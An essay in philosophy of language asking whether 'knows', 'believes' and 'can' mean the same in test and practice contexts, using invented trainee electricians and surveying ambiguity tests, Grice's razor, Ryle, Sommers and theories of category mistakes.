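# Whether "Knows", "Believes" and "Can" Keep One Meaning in Tests and in Practice

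## What it would mean for "knows" to change its meaning

People use "know", "believe" and "can" to describe what others have learned and what to expect of them. A teacher uses these words after marking an exam, and a supervisor uses them after watching someone work. The two usually agree. When they disagree, it is hard to say what the words describe. The word may have several senses, or one sense whose content changes with the situation, or the teacher and supervisor may be looking at different evidence about the same thing. Philosophers and linguists have long argued over such cases. The question now matters in practice for language models, programs trained on large amounts of text, because a model may state a rule correctly when asked and then break it in the middle of a task. But the question arises for people first, and two invented trainees can illustrate it.

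Mira and Tomas are training as electricians. The first rule their college teaches is that the power must be off before you open a socket. In her written exam, Mira states the rule and explains the reason for it. A week later, on a job, she opens a live socket. Tomas turns the power off at the fuse box every time, even when nobody is watching, but he gets the exam question about the rule wrong.

Mira's examiner, who has the exam paper, says that she knows the rule, while her foreman, who saw what she did at the socket, says that she doesn't. Each remark sounds reasonable on its own. It is harder to say whether she believes the rule. She would sincerely insist that the power must be off, so it seems strange to deny that she believes it, but people who believe that a wire could kill them do not usually put a screwdriver near it. In one way she plainly can follow the rule, because nothing stopped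 her from reaching the switch. But an employer who asked whether she can follow safety rules would still want to know that she left the power on.

Tomas can follow the rule, since he does, but whether he knows or believes it depends partly on why he failed the question, so his case is not exactly the reverse of hers. He may have misread the question, or he may be bad at putting his own practice into words. Or he may only be copying an older colleague, with no idea that going to the fuse box has anything to do with electric shock.

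An *ascription* is a sentence that says someone knows, believes or can do something. The exam is a *test context*, where somebody poses a question or task to find out what the subject knows or can do. The job is a *practice context*, where the subject acts for some other purpose and the knowledge or ability matters to the outcome. The examiner's ascription and the foreman's denial concern the same woman and the same rule, but they come from different contexts. Whether they contradict each other depends on whether "knows" means the same thing in both.

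### Six diagnoses

The most drastic possibility is *homonymy*, in which one form has unrelated meanings, as "bank" does for the side of a river and for a lender. If "knows" worked like that, the examiner and the foreman would not be disagreeing, and there would be no reason to expect good exam papers to go with safe work. Colleges set written exams because they do expect this, so homonymy is hard to take seriously here. The "bank" example also makes "unrelated" seem clearer than it is. Liu (2025), in *Polysemy and Philosophy*, lists three criteria: speakers' intuitions, a shared word history and the way the mind stores the meanings. These criteria can conflict. Liebesman and Magidor (2022), in *Ambiguity Tests, Polysemy, and Copredication*, point out that even the two meanings of "bank" share an origin.

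*Polysemy* is much more plausible. A polysemous word has several related senses, as "paper" does for a material and for an article. Aristotle's example was "healthy", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) presents as a special case because one sense is primary. A person is healthy in the primary sense, a diet is healthy because it promotes health in people, and urine is healthy because it is a sign of health. "Knows" might work the same way. Perhaps Mira's conduct would show whether she knows the rule in the primary sense, and a good exam answer would mean she knows it in a derived sense, because the answer is a sign of primary knowledge. Or the exam sense might be the primary one. Either way, the examiner and the foreman could both be right, and an employer who asked "Does she know it?" would have to say in which sense. Liu lists published arguments that "know",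 "belief" and "can" are each polysemous.

A *context-sensitive* word has a single meaning, but what a speaker says with it depends on the situation. "Here" picks out different places for different speakers. "Tall" is closer to the present case, since a man may be tall for a jockey and short for a philosopher. According to Liu, speakers learn a stock of conventional uses for a polysemous word, but for a word like "here" they learn a rule whose result depends on the circumstances. In Mira's case, "knows" would always mean something like "meets the standard in force", with a low standard in the exam hall and a high one next to a live wire. Both remarks could again be true, but a dictionary could not list a sense for each standard, since the standard could vary by any amount from one situation to the next.

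The senses of a word may also stand for different kinds of thing. Bach (1998), in *Ambiguity*, asks how two people can have the same idea, say of a unicorn. This seems puzzling until one distinguishes an idea as an event in one person's mind from an idea as a concept that many people can share. Philosophers call this a difference of *logical type*, and it amounts to polysemy with an additional claim about what the senses stand for. On such a view, the examiner might be reporting an event in the exam hall, while the foreman describes a lasting condition of Mira's. Their reports could not then contradict each other, because they would be about different kinds of thing.

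A speaker may also use a word loosely or figuratively. In Liu's example, someone watching a friend on the monkey bars says "John is a gibbon", and dictionaries don't need to add "agile human" as a sense of "gibbon". If the foreman was talking this way, "She doesn't know the rule" was an exaggeration of "She might as well not know it", which is useful though literally false. Or perhaps the examiner was speaking loosely, and meant that Mira is near enough to knowing the rule to get a certificate. On either account, only one of them spoke the literal truth. The boundary between loose use and polysemy moves over time, because a loose use that catches on becomes a sense. "Deadline", for example, once meant a line that people would be killed for crossing, and "time limit" is now its ordinary sense.

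The last diagnosis is that "knows" keeps one meaning. When a nurse feels a child's forehead, a doctor reads a thermometer, and they disagree about whether the child has a fever, nobody thinks they mean different things by "fever". If "knows" works the same way, the exam paper and the live socket are two pieces of evidence about one fact, so the examiner and the foreman contradict each other and at least one of them is wrong.

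A word can also have one *general* meaning that different things satisfy in different ways, which is easy to confuse with a change of meaning. "Uncle", for example, has one sense that covers both mothers' brothers and fathers' brothers. If "knows the rule" is general in that way, so that either being able to state the rule or reliably acting on it is enough, then Mira and Tomas both know the rule and the foreman is mistaken about Mira.

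### Tests for more than one sense

A sentence must be open to more than one understanding to be ambiguous, but that is not sufficient. "Mira knows the rule" can clearly be understood in two ways, yet it may still have only one meaning. Zwicky and Sadock's *Ambiguity Tests and How to Fail Them* (1975), which linguists still treat as the standard source, illustrates this with "My sister is the Ruritanian Secretary of State." The sister could be older or younger, and her appointment recent or old, but the sentence is not ambiguous on these points because it simply doesn't specify them.

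They also reject the common shortcut of testing for ambiguity by adding a word that forces one reading. "She wore a sweater" does not have two senses just because one can specify a white sweater or a coloured one. If the sentence leaves the colour unspecified, the added word supplies it, and if the sentence is ambiguous, the added word selects a reading, so the addition is not evidence either way. Likewise, the usefulness of phrases such as "knows it in theory" and "knows it in practice" does not show that "knows" on its own has two senses.

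Three other tests work better. The first joins two uses under a single occurrence of the word. In an old joke, a woman "came home in a flood of tears and a sedan-chair". Either half would be normal alone, but "came home in" does not comfortably fit both at once. Linguists call this effect *zeugma*. Similarly, a colour can be light and a feather can be light, but "The colours and the feathers are light" sounds wrong, because "light" would have to mean "pale" and "not heavy" at once. By contrast, most people have no trouble with "Toronto and numbers exist".

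People disagree about how these sentences sound. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought it a poor joke to say that the tide, hopes and the average age of death are all rising, and he thought the same of saying that prime numbers and navies both exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his judgment about the second sentence has attracted much scorn. Philosophers have disagreed in the same way over joined uses of "knows". Even when people agree that a sentence sounds like a joke, the reason may not be that a word has changed its meaning. It is funny to say that someone is in therapy and the Mafia, but "in" could still have one very general meaning, roughly containment of whatever sort suits the object.

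Such sentences can also sound odd for other reasons. Liebesman and Magidor give the example of saying that *War and Peace* is well written and so is one's last e-mail, which is strange only because nobody normally mentions the two together. Small changes of wording also matter. It sounds wrong to call a dissertation "thought provoking and yellowed with age", but much better to call it still thought provoking although yellowed with age. Words like "tall" can produce the same effect. If James wants to meet a man who is tall for a philosopher and Jane wants to meet one who is tall for a jockey, "James and Jane want to meet a tall man" sounds odd, although "tall" is not ambiguous. The oddness is therefore some evidence that the word's contribution varies, but it does not show whether polysemy or context-sensitivity is responsible.

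The opposite failure has caused more argument. "The book on the shelf is a bestseller" sounds natural, but the thing on the shelf seems to be a lump of paper, and the bestseller seems to be a text of which millions of people own copies. A number of philosophers conclude that the joining test misses polysemy, which would make it useless for "knows", where any second sense would surely be related to the first. Liebesman and Magidor reply that the sentence counts against the test only if it forces "book" into two senses at once. They argue that it doesn't, because a text can itself be on a shelf by way of its copies. This defence depends on their own theory, since on other theories the sentence does need both senses. They add that even if the test works, a natural-sounding sentence shows only that the word has one sense in that sentence. The word may have another sense elsewhere, and they think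 "book" does, because "The book on the shelf is red and was printed in millions of copies" sounds wrong.

The second test is to affirm and deny the word of the same subject and see whether the result is a contradiction. "That bank isn't a bank" is clumsy but could be true of a riverside. "She is an aunt but she isn't an aunt" could not be true of anyone, so "aunt" has a single sense that doesn't specify whose sister she is. Zwicky and Sadock contrast "dog" with "lion". "That dog isn't a dog; it's a bitch" makes sense because "dog" can mean either the species or the male, but "That lion isn't a lion; it's a lioness" is a contradiction.

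This test works best when the senses are very different. When one sense adds something to the other, as the sense of "dog" that means a male adds to the sense that means the species, the sentence still has a contradictory reading, and it may take a trained ear to find the consistent one. Any extra sense of "knows" might well be of this kind, adding acting on the rule to being able to state it. Words that are not ambiguous can also pass the test. With enough stress on the second "tall", two people who disagree about the relevant height can make sense of "That man is tall but he's not tall", and figures of speech can also confuse the results. The foreman might well say of Mira that she knows the rule and she doesn't. We would understand him, but that could be because "knows" has two senses, because the standard for knowing shifted in mid-sentence, or because he was exaggerating.

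The third test is whether other languages have separate words for the alleged senses. The philosopher Saul Kripke reasoned that if "bank" is ambiguous, some other languages should have a different word for each meaning, since the same accident is unlikely to occur in every language. If no language separates the alleged senses, or if we would be surprised to find one that did, the word probably expresses one concept.

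This reasoning is good when a word has unrelated senses by accident (homonymy). But Satta, in *A Linguistic Grounding for a Polysemy Theory of 'Knows'*, objects that when the senses are related (polysemy), whatever led English speakers to extend a word's meaning may have led speakers of other languages to extend theirs in the same way. The philosopher Jason Stanley had dismissed the idea that "know" is ambiguous, arguing that other languages are unlikely to have separate words for the different senses. If Satta is right, the absence of such words would count against homonymy but would not rule out polysemy.

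Finding separate words in another language does not settle whether an English word is ambiguous, either. Mandarin has *nǎinai* for a father's mother and *wàipó* for a mother's mother, and Croatian separates a father's brother (*stric*) from a mother's (*ujak*). That does not make "grandmother" and "uncle" ambiguous, because they are just more general words. Zwicky and Sadock pointed out in 1975 that if some language marks a distinction, a word *could* be ambiguous about it, but the foreign vocabulary does not show that the word is.

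Taken together, the tests are fairly good at detecting homonymy, but hardly anyone would propose that "knows" is homonymous. They are weakest at distinguishing polysemy from context-sensitivity and from generality.

### Grice's principle

Because the tests are often inconclusive, philosophers rely on a rule about the burden of proof. The best-known version is Paul Grice's Modified Occam's Razor: "Senses are not to be multiplied beyond necessity". It rests on his distinction between what a sentence means and what a speaker conveys by using it. "He has not been convicted of a crime yet" means only that he has not been convicted so far, but a listener will gather that he is probably a criminal. Grice called such a suggestion a *conversational implicature*, which the hearer can work out by assuming that the speaker is being cooperative and relevant.

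Bianchi (2013), in *Implicating*, explains how this avoids adding extra senses to a word. A simple meaning, together with what speakers can convey in context, accounts for much richer messages. The usual example is "or". "Bill will visit France or Germany" normally suggests that he won't visit both, but the speaker can add, without contradiction, that Bill will drive through both. A suggestion that the speaker can cancel in this way is probably not part of the meaning, so "or" probably doesn't need a second, exclusive sense.

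When the examiner says "Mira knows the rule", he or she invites the employer to expect safe work, because employers ask in order to find out whether someone will work safely. The examiner can cancel that expectation by adding, "but I wouldn't leave her alone with a socket." The combined sentence does not sound contradictory, which is some reason to think that the expectation comes from the conversation rather than from a special practical sense of "knows".

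It is only some reason, however, because if the word did have two senses, the examiner could be using the weaker one in the first half of that sentence, and it would be just as consistent. The principle favours the single sense *other things being equal*, so whoever proposes the extra sense has to justify it. Kripke called positing ambiguities when in trouble "the lazy man's approach in philosophy", since anyone with a refuted theory of knowledge can say that the counterexample used "knows" in a special sense.

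Grice's principle cannot show that a word has just one sense, because "beyond necessity" leaves open how many senses are necessary, and some words, such as "bank", need two. Nor does it identify what the single sense is when a word has only one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on implicature describes two accounts of why people demand more justification for "knows" on some occasions than on others. On the first, the verb has a strict meaning, and we apply it loosely to people who come close to meeting it. On the second, its meaning is undemanding, and we deny that people know in order to convey that they can't rule out some possibility that matters. Both accounts give the verb one sense, so Grice's principle gives no reason to prefer either. In Mira's case, the examiner would be the one speaking loosely on the first account, and the foreman would be on the second.

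Grice's explanations are parsimonious only if his general principles of conversation predict what speakers convey, and the same entry argues that they predict far too much. On the standard reasoning, someone who says "Some athletes smoke" could have said "All athletes smoke" but did not, and therefore means that not all do. But the speaker could also have said "*Only* some athletes smoke". By the same steps, not saying so should convey that it is false that only some do, and so that all of them smoke, which is the opposite result. If a separate convention has to settle which of these suggestions people actually make, the implicature requires an extra assumption. *Modified occam's razor* (2005) accepts that arguments from parsimony are notoriously troublesome and looks for firmer support in how children acquire the meanings of words. That would make the principle partly an empirical claim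 about learners.

Grice's principle is that senses should not be multiplied beyond necessity. A context-sensitive word has only one sense, so the principle as worded does not count against the view that "knows" is context-sensitive. *Grice's razor* (2007) extends the principle to argue against that view. The extension may be reasonable, but it needs its own defence.

### Meaning, truth conditions and evidence

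Much of the difficulty over Mira comes from confusing three questions. The first is about the *meaning* of "knows", which competent English speakers share and bring to every sentence containing the word. The second is about *truth conditions*, or what must be true of Mira for this ascription, made on this occasion, to be true. The third is about *evidence*, or what gives anyone reason to think that the condition holds.

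The answers can vary separately. "I am hungry" has one meaning, but its truth depends on whether Mira is hungry when she says it and on whether Tomas is hungry when he does. With "uncle", the meaning and the condition both stay the same, but different family trees can satisfy the condition. In the fever example, all of these stay the same and only the instruments differ. Examiners and foremen rely on different evidence, but to conclude that they mean different things by "knows", we would have to assume that a word's meaning consists in the evidence for applying it, which few people would accept for "fever".

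The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) recounts a pair of examples from Grice and Peter Strawson that helps to locate the line. If someone says that a neighbour's three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types, a difficult piece of mathematical logic, we don't believe it, but we know what would persuade us. If the speaker says instead that the three-year-old is an adult, no further observation of the child would persuade us, and we would conclude that the speaker was using the words in a new way or saying nothing at all.

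"Mira knows the rule, and she opened a live socket" resembles the first case. We can easily imagine that she was in a hurry, or that someone had told her the circuit was dead. The meaning of "knows" therefore allows for one lapse, which is at most evidence that she doesn't know the rule. Her behavior is harder to explain if she recites the rule perfectly for ten years and never once acts on it, even though the switch is always in reach and nobody is rushing her. At some point, if someone still said "but she knows it", we might wonder what he meant by the verb, and even more so if he said "but she believes it".

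There may be no exact point at which a word like "knows" changes its meaning. The philosopher W. V. Quine and his followers doubted that there is a factual difference between changing what one means by a word and changing what one believes about the thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Grice illustrates the doubt with the word "mass". For Newton, an object's mass doesn't depend on its motion, while for Einstein it increases with velocity. Grice and Strawson held that physicists who accepted relativity must either have given the word a new meaning or have learned something new about mass. Quineans replied that no evidence could decide between the two without begging the question.

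If the colleges all agreed to say that a person "knows" a safety rule only after following it for a year, the same puzzle would arise about them. It is less troubling for the examiner and the foreman, who speak the same English on the same day and can ask each other what they meant. Even if they found that they mean the same by "knows" and require the same of Mira, they could still disagree about what one open socket proves. They would also still have to find out whether Tomas's wrong answer reflects a gap in what he knows or only a badly worded question. It would help to ask him aloud, at the fuse box, why he is there.

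## Logical types and category mistakes

According to one of the six diagnoses, "knows" stands for one kind of thing when the examiner uses it and another kind when the foreman does. To assess this, we need a way to tell when two expressions differ in logical type. Philosophers look at which words each expression can sensibly combine with and what follows from the resulting sentences. A *category mistake* is a sentence that is odd because it applies a word to the wrong kind of thing, such as "The number two is blue". The notion of a type comes from mathematical logic, where it had a precise use, and it has been much harder to apply to ordinary words.

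### Russell's restriction

Bertrand Russell discovered a contradiction in Gottlob Frege's system of logic. Most sets are not members of themselves. The set of teaspoons, for instance, is not a teaspoon. But the set of all things that are not teaspoons isn't a teaspoon either, so it seems to be a member of itself. Russell considered the set R of all sets that are not members of themselves. If R is a member of itself, it fails the condition for membership, so it is not a member. If R is not a member of itself, it meets the condition, so it is a member.

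Russell's solution was to reject the question. The encyclopedia article *Categories* gives his principle as "whatever involves all of a collection must not be one of the collection". Individual things such as teaspoons are on the lowest level, sets of individuals are on the next, sets of those sets are on the one above, and so on. In the simplest version, "x is a member of y" makes sense only if y is exactly one level above x. No set is a level above itself, so "R is a member of R" and "R is not a member of R" are both nonsense. Russell needed to exclude both because if he had only called the first sentence false, the second would have been true, and the contradiction would have returned.

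The restriction also excludes sentences that cause no paradox. "The set of white things is a white thing" sounds simply false, but under Russell's theory it is nonsense. The theory is also hard to state, because a statement about the types of all things seems to break the theory's own rule. Russell therefore came to speak of types of expressions. "A table" and "the colour white" differ in type because only "a table" makes a meaningful sentence when put in the blank in "___ is white".

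Logicians have since constructed systems that avoid the contradiction and allow some of the sentences Russell excluded. This makes it doubtful that he discovered that those sentences are nonsense in English. He may only have designed a language in which nobody can form them.

### Sentence frames

Gilbert Ryle wanted to find logical types in the language people already speak. In *Categories*, Ryle (1938) complained that logicians had studied only nonsense like "I am now lying", which people can reach by seemingly valid arguments. "Saturday is in bed" is also nonsense, although nobody would say it except on purpose, and he thought it breaks the same general sort of rule.

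If we remove the subject from a sentence, we get what Ryle called a sentence frame, such as "___ is in bed". The gap takes a noun or something like one, so "Saturday is in bed" is grammatical, but it is absurd in a way that "Socrates is in bed" is not. Ryle's criterion is that two expressions differ in type if at least one frame makes sense with one of them and is absurd with the other. Strictly, he was classifying what the expressions signify. He chose the word "absurd" over "meaningless" because people also use "meaningless" for made-up words like "brillig" and for jumbled sentences.

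The criterion can show only that two expressions differ in type, never that they share one, because there is always another frame to try. Ryle's example was "I" and "the writer of this paper". Both fit countless frames, but only "I" fits "___ never wrote a paper". The example is awkward for him because both expressions stood for the same man when he wrote it. "The writer of this paper never wrote a paper" also seems to be absurd because it contradicts itself, whereas "Saturday is in bed" is a category mistake, and Ryle's criterion doesn't distinguish the two. He ended the paper by asking what the tests of absurdity are, without answering.

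Ryle did link types to inference. He held that knowing a proposition's logical form means knowing which propositions it implies, which it is compatible with and which it rules out. For "knows", checking these relations is more promising than listening for absurdity, because "Mira knows the rule" sounds normal both in the exam hall and on the job.

The best-known examples of category mistakes come from a later book, Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). A visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields, museums and offices, and then asks where the university is. He has already seen it, because the university is just the way these places are organised. A child makes the same mistake if he watches the battalions, batteries and squadrons of a division march past and then asks when the division is coming. Ryle thought that philosophers influenced by Descartes had made this mistake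 about the mind by treating it as a second thing alongside the body and taking words like "know" and "believe" to report hidden events inside it.

"Where is the university?" is not an absurd sentence. In a town with a single campus it would be a sensible question, and the mistake Ryle's visitor makes is about what sort of thing this university is. Ryle connected such mistakes with absurdity by joining terms in one sentence. A shopper can say that she bought a left-hand glove and a right-hand glove, but not that she bought a left-hand glove, a right-hand glove and a pair of gloves. Even here, the trouble is only that she has counted the same gloves twice. If she had bought four gloves, the sentence would be true, and "bought" would have one meaning throughout.

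Readers still disagree about exactly what Ryle was objecting to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ofra Magidor finds it far from clear what he took the central mistake about the mind to be. Jonah Goldwater thinks all the category mistakes in the book are like the one about gloves, in which someone lists together things that share no common category.

### Chairs, tables and Sommers's tree

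In *A Note on Categories*, Smart (1953) shows that Ryle's criterion separates too many types. "The seat of the chair is hard" is an ordinary remark, but "The seat of the table is hard" is absurd. The criterion therefore puts "chair" and "table" in different types, and if these two nouns differ in type, probably almost any two do.

Some examples are harder to dismiss than the sentence about the table, which one could argue is not a real category mistake because tables just happen not to have seats. Hebrew has a verb for picking grapes that does not apply to other fruit, and a verb for putting on socks that does not apply to other clothes. Using the grape verb for dates is odd in much the same way as calling a number blue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Category Mistakes* points out that such verbs would put grapes and figs in different types, and socks and shoes as well.

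The American philosopher Fred Sommers tried to repair the criterion in a series of papers that began in 1959. A descriptive word's *range*, as we use the term here, is the set of all things to which it makes sense to apply or deny the word. The range of "green" includes both grass and blood, because calling blood green is false but makes sense. It doesn't include the number two. Sommers's law says that any two ranges either have nothing in common or one lies wholly inside the other. The ranges therefore form a tree, with the widest at the top.

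This makes Smart's example much less alarming. The small range of "has a hard seat" lies inside the range of "is made of wood", which includes tables as well as chairs. Chairs and tables separate at a low branch, far below the one near the top where chairs and Saturdays separate. We therefore don't have to treat every difference that a frame reveals as equally deep.

The law also provides a test for ambiguity. It makes sense to call a knife or a musical note sharp, but not a funeral. A note or a funeral can begin at noon, but a knife can't. The ranges of "sharp" and "began at noon" overlap at notes, but neither contains the other. If the law is true, one of these expressions must have two senses, and "sharp" is the obvious candidate. Aristotle reached the same conclusion by considering whether things can be compared in sharpness. Two knives can be equally sharp, and so can two notes, but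 a note cannot be as sharp as a knife.

Other results of the law are harder to accept. "Weighs sixty kilos" applies to Mira and to a sack of cement but not to a government, while "apologised" applies to Mira and to a government but not to the sack. If neither expression is ambiguous, the law implies that "Mira" stands for two things, one that weighs sixty kilos and one that apologises. Ryle introduced the idea of a category mistake to stop philosophers from dividing people up like this. We could avoid the result by saying that governments apologise in a special sense, but then we could explain away any counterexample by claiming that it contains an ambiguity. We would have to know which words are ambiguous before we could apply the law, so it cannot be independent evidence that "knows" is ambiguous.

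The law has influenced work outside philosophy. *Semantic and Conceptual Development*, by the psychologist Keil (1979), starts from Sommers's claim that our knowledge of what kinds of things exist has a definite structure. Philosophers have been less satisfied. Dancy (2014), in *Ryle and Strawson on Category Mistakes*, says the difficulties in Ryle's account are now well recognised and argues that a later proposal by Peter Strawson does not fully succeed either.

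### Can one word have several types?

Ryle also thought that a single word can change its logical type from one sentence to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* quotes a 1945 lecture in which he applied this to most or all expressions. He thought the ideas that an ordinary word expresses in different contexts are closely connected, like different inflections of the same root, and that a good translation of the word will usually vary in the same way. He distinguished such words from "pun-words" like "bank", which have different meanings only by accident.

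He illustrated this with his joke about the tide, hopes and the average age of death all rising, and he applied the same idea to minds and bodies. He thought it proper to say that minds exist and proper to say that bodies exist, but not to add them up as two sorts of existing thing, because "exist" has a different sense in each sentence.

Ryle's reasoning here goes back to his 1938 paper. He says that if the gap in a frame accepts subjects of different types, the gap is ambiguous in type, and a better notation would remove the ambiguity. Russell's notation does this by treating a teaspoon's membership in a set as a different relation from a set's membership in a set of sets. But in ordinary language, this leads back to Smart's objection. If chairs and tables differ in type, then the gap in "___ is made of wood" is ambiguous, and "made of wood" should have one sense for chairs and another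 for tables, which nobody believes. Either Ryle's criterion finds too many differences in type, or a word can keep one sense when applied to subjects of different types.

W. V. Quine took the second view in *Word and Object* (1960). He relied on the test of whether a word can be both affirmed and denied of the same thing. "Light" passes, because a dark feather is light in weight but not in colour. We apply "hard" to both chairs and questions. If no one would ever deny that a hard question is hard on the grounds that it isn't hard in the way a chair is, Quine saw no reason why the word shouldn't have one broad sense that is true of both. He admitted that "The chair and questions were hard" sounds a little like a joke, but suggested that this is only because chairs and questions are so unlike each other.

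Children learn to speak of hard questions fairly late, by extending the word "hard" from things like chairs, and Quine was unsure whether to describe this as adding a second sense or widening the first. But he was blunt about "exists" and "true". He thought philosophers had insisted on two senses of these words without any evidence, citing Ryle as an example. In an earlier essay, *On What There Is*, he had explained that nobody asks where the cube root of 27 is because a cube root is not the sort of thing that has a location, so we don't need a special, placeless sense of "exists" to explain why it has none.

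### What would decide between Ryle and Quine

Quine's test gives him more trouble over "hard" than he allowed. Suppose the candidates in a drawing exam have to draw a soft, heavily buttoned armchair. One of them could say afterwards that the chair was hard, meaning difficult, and the examiner, having just sat in it, could truly say that it was not hard. This looks just like the case of the dark feather. Quine could reply that the candidate's remark was short for "hard to draw", and that the missing words account for the difference. To decide whether he is right, we would have to find out whether "hard" needs the same completion when people apply it to questions. Detailed linguistic evidence could settle this.

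Unlike the senses of "light", the two senses of "exists" apply to different kinds of subject on Ryle's view, so there may be nothing that exists in one sense and fails to exist in the other. It is false that a dark feather is light in colour, even if it is light in weight, but it is absurd rather than false to say that a number exists in the bodily sense. Quine's test therefore cannot confirm that "exists" has two senses even if Ryle is right, which is part of why the two sides made so little progress.

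We could instead compare what follows from the sentences, as Ryle himself recommended. If prime numbers exist, there is at least one prime number, and the same holds for navies. If navies exist, it also follows that something costs money to run. Nothing of the kind follows for prime numbers, but that is because of what navies are. Similarly, whatever is rising, whether the tide or an average, is now higher on some scale than it was before, and the scales differ because tides and averages differ. As long as we can attribute every difference in consequences to the subject, we don't need to give the word a second sense. To show that we do, Ryle's side needs a difference that remains when the subject stays the same.

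"Knows" is easier to investigate than "exists" in one respect, because the examiner and the foreman are talking about the same woman and the same rule when they disagree. If different things follow from "Mira knows the rule" on the two occasions, we cannot explain this by saying that the sentence is about different kinds of thing, as we could if we were comparing the existence of a number with that of a navy.

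### Why category mistakes are odd

The conclusions we can draw about a word from a category mistake depend on why the sentence is odd. Magidor's *Category Mistakes*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveys the explanations philosophers and linguists have offered. Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "category mistake". Theorists begin with clear examples like "The number two is green" and ask what is wrong with them.

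The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in 1965 that category mistakes are ungrammatical. English grammar seems to separate people from things, since we say "the boy who is next to the table" but not "the book who is next to the table". If grammar marks whether a noun stands for a living or lifeless thing, it could also mark which nouns a verb accepts. The Hebrew verbs are a problem for this idea too, because grammar would need separate markings for grapes and socks, although no other grammatical rule depends on whether something is a grape.

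A better-known argument against Chomsky's view puts the odd sentence inside a longer one. Putting an ungrammatical string after "said that" does not make it grammatical, so "John said that rides boy the on" is as ungrammatical as "rides boy the on." But "John said that the number two is green" is a perfectly good sentence that may well be true, and so is "Jane dreamt that her toothbrush is pregnant." "The number two is green" is therefore probably grammatical on its own.

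Many philosophers and linguists have held that category mistakes are grammatical but meaningless. The report about John also counts against this view, if the meaning of a sentence is built from the meanings of its parts. We understand what John said, and it is hard to see how we could if the words after "that" contributed no meaning. This argument is less conclusive than the one about grammar. To test it, we would need to put another sentence that everybody agrees is grammatical but meaningless after "John said that", and the only candidates are category mistakes themselves. Some philosophers also deny that the clause after "that" is a part of the report in the relevant way.

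It is also difficult to prevent such sentences from having meanings. Suppose the meaning of "green" is a rule that assigns true to green things and false to everything else, and that a name contributes the thing it names. This explains what "The desk is green" means, but it also gives "The number two is green" a meaning. A theorist who wants category mistakes to be meaningless has to block exactly those combinations.

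The argument from context is stronger. "That is green" is a normal thing to say while pointing at a pen. If we have been discussing the number two and "that" refers to it, the same words sound absurd. But whether a sentence is grammatical and has a meaning in English does not depend on what "that" refers to on a given occasion. "That is green" is grammatical and meaningful when the speaker means the pen, so it must also be grammatical and meaningful, though odd, when the speaker means the number.

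The sentence could still have a meaning but no *content*, so that a speaker who uses it on this occasion claims nothing. On one version of this view, "green" is very sensitive to context, and talk of numbers provides too little context to settle which colour property the speaker means. But suppose someone says, "This pen is green. So is the number two." The first sentence settles which property the speaker means, and the second is still odd.

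Another version is that the property and the number each have a content, but the two contents cannot be combined. Magidor answers this with a sentence that is not itself odd. While thinking about a table, I say, "The thing I am thinking about is green." I have clearly claimed something. If I had been thinking about the number two instead, the truth of that same claim would have depended on whether the number two was green. So there seem to be claims that attribute colours to numbers, whatever we decide about their truth.

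The philosopher Timothy Williamson has argued that every claim is either true or false, including category mistakes such as "Two is green." He relies on two seemingly obvious principles: the claim that two is green is true if and only if two is green, and it is false if and only if two is not green. Suppose the claim is neither true nor false. Since it is not true, two is not green. Since it is not false, it is not the case that two is not green, which is a contradiction. One can avoid the contradiction by rejecting the principles, and some philosophers think we must do so anyway because of paradoxes like "This sentence is false." But it would be rash to reject them just to explain why category mistakes sound odd.

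If a sentence has no truth value whenever one of its parts has none, then even "Something is green" is not true, because it covers numbers as well as grass. On a more lenient rule, a sentence joined by "and" is false if either half is false, even if the other half has no truth value. "The number two is green and Lisbon is the capital of France" is then false and should sound no worse than any other falsehood, but most people would still find it odd.

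Obvious falsehoods may be pointless to say, but that does not explain why category mistakes such as "The number two is green" sound odd. "2 + 2 = 5" is obviously false, but nobody is tempted to call it meaningless. And "The number two isn't green", which should be obviously true, sounds just as odd as the sentence it denies.

Magidor favours an explanation that likens category mistakes to "George stopped smoking". A speaker who says this takes it for granted that George used to smoke, and so does one who says that he hasn't stopped. Linguists call what the speaker takes for granted a *presupposition*. If "green" presupposes that its subject has a colour, that explains why it is odd to say that the number two is green and equally odd to say that it isn't. The explanation also predicts that the oddness will go away when the speaker states the presupposition first. "If numbers have colours,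 then the number two is green" is a strange thing to say, but not odd in the same way.

Magidor argues that "green" does not presuppose a subject of a certain type, namely a physical object. Suppose a philosopher tells an audience that after-images are not physical objects but do have colours, and then says, "This after-image is green." The last sentence isn't odd, because it requires only that the after-image has a colour. Similarly, a mathematician who has explained that polynomials can be prime or composite may go on to call one of them prime.

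The main weakness of this explanation is that it makes category mistakes so much like other failed presuppositions. If George never smoked, "George stopped smoking" is an inappropriate thing to say, but it doesn't seem to put George in the wrong category. The explanation also doesn't settle whether "The number two is green" is false or has no truth value, though Magidor herself thinks it is false. Still, the explanation fits the longer sentences better than its rivals do, and it fits the argument from context, because what people take for granted changes from one conversation to the next.

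### What oddness can show

"The priest is pregnant" sounds like a category mistake to people who assume that all priests are men, but it is an ordinary sentence to people who know of churches that ordain women. Nobody would say that the word "pregnant" acquired a new sense, or a new logical type, when those churches changed their rules. The rules changed only who could be a priest. The sentence sounded odd because its subject seemed unsuitable for the word, and the oddness disappeared when the subject no longer seemed so.

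A category mistake is usually evidence that the word has kept its type. "This pen is green. So is the number two" is odd because "green" means the same for the number as it did for the pen. If "green" could take on a sense that suited numbers, the sentence would be fine. "Hopes are rising" would sound normal whether "rising" had adapted to its subject, as Ryle could suggest, or had one broad sense all along, as Quine held, so a sentence's sounding normal does not show which view is right.

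Saying that a subject is the wrong kind of thing for a word is therefore different from saying that the word changes its type. If it sounds odd to say that a language model knows something, that is a reason to ask what kind of thing the model is, but it doesn't show that "knows" has several types. Mira is the right kind of subject for "knows" both in the exam hall and at the socket, so neither remark sounds odd. Anyone who thinks the word changes its type between the two has to find the difference in what follows from each remark.

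A month after Mira's test, an employer can sensibly ask whether she still knows the rule, and if she has forgotten it, the answer is no. The question would make no sense if the examiner's "She knows the rule" only reported an event, Mira's writing the correct answer, because she finished writing it during the test and can't still be doing it.

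## Capacities, tendencies and events

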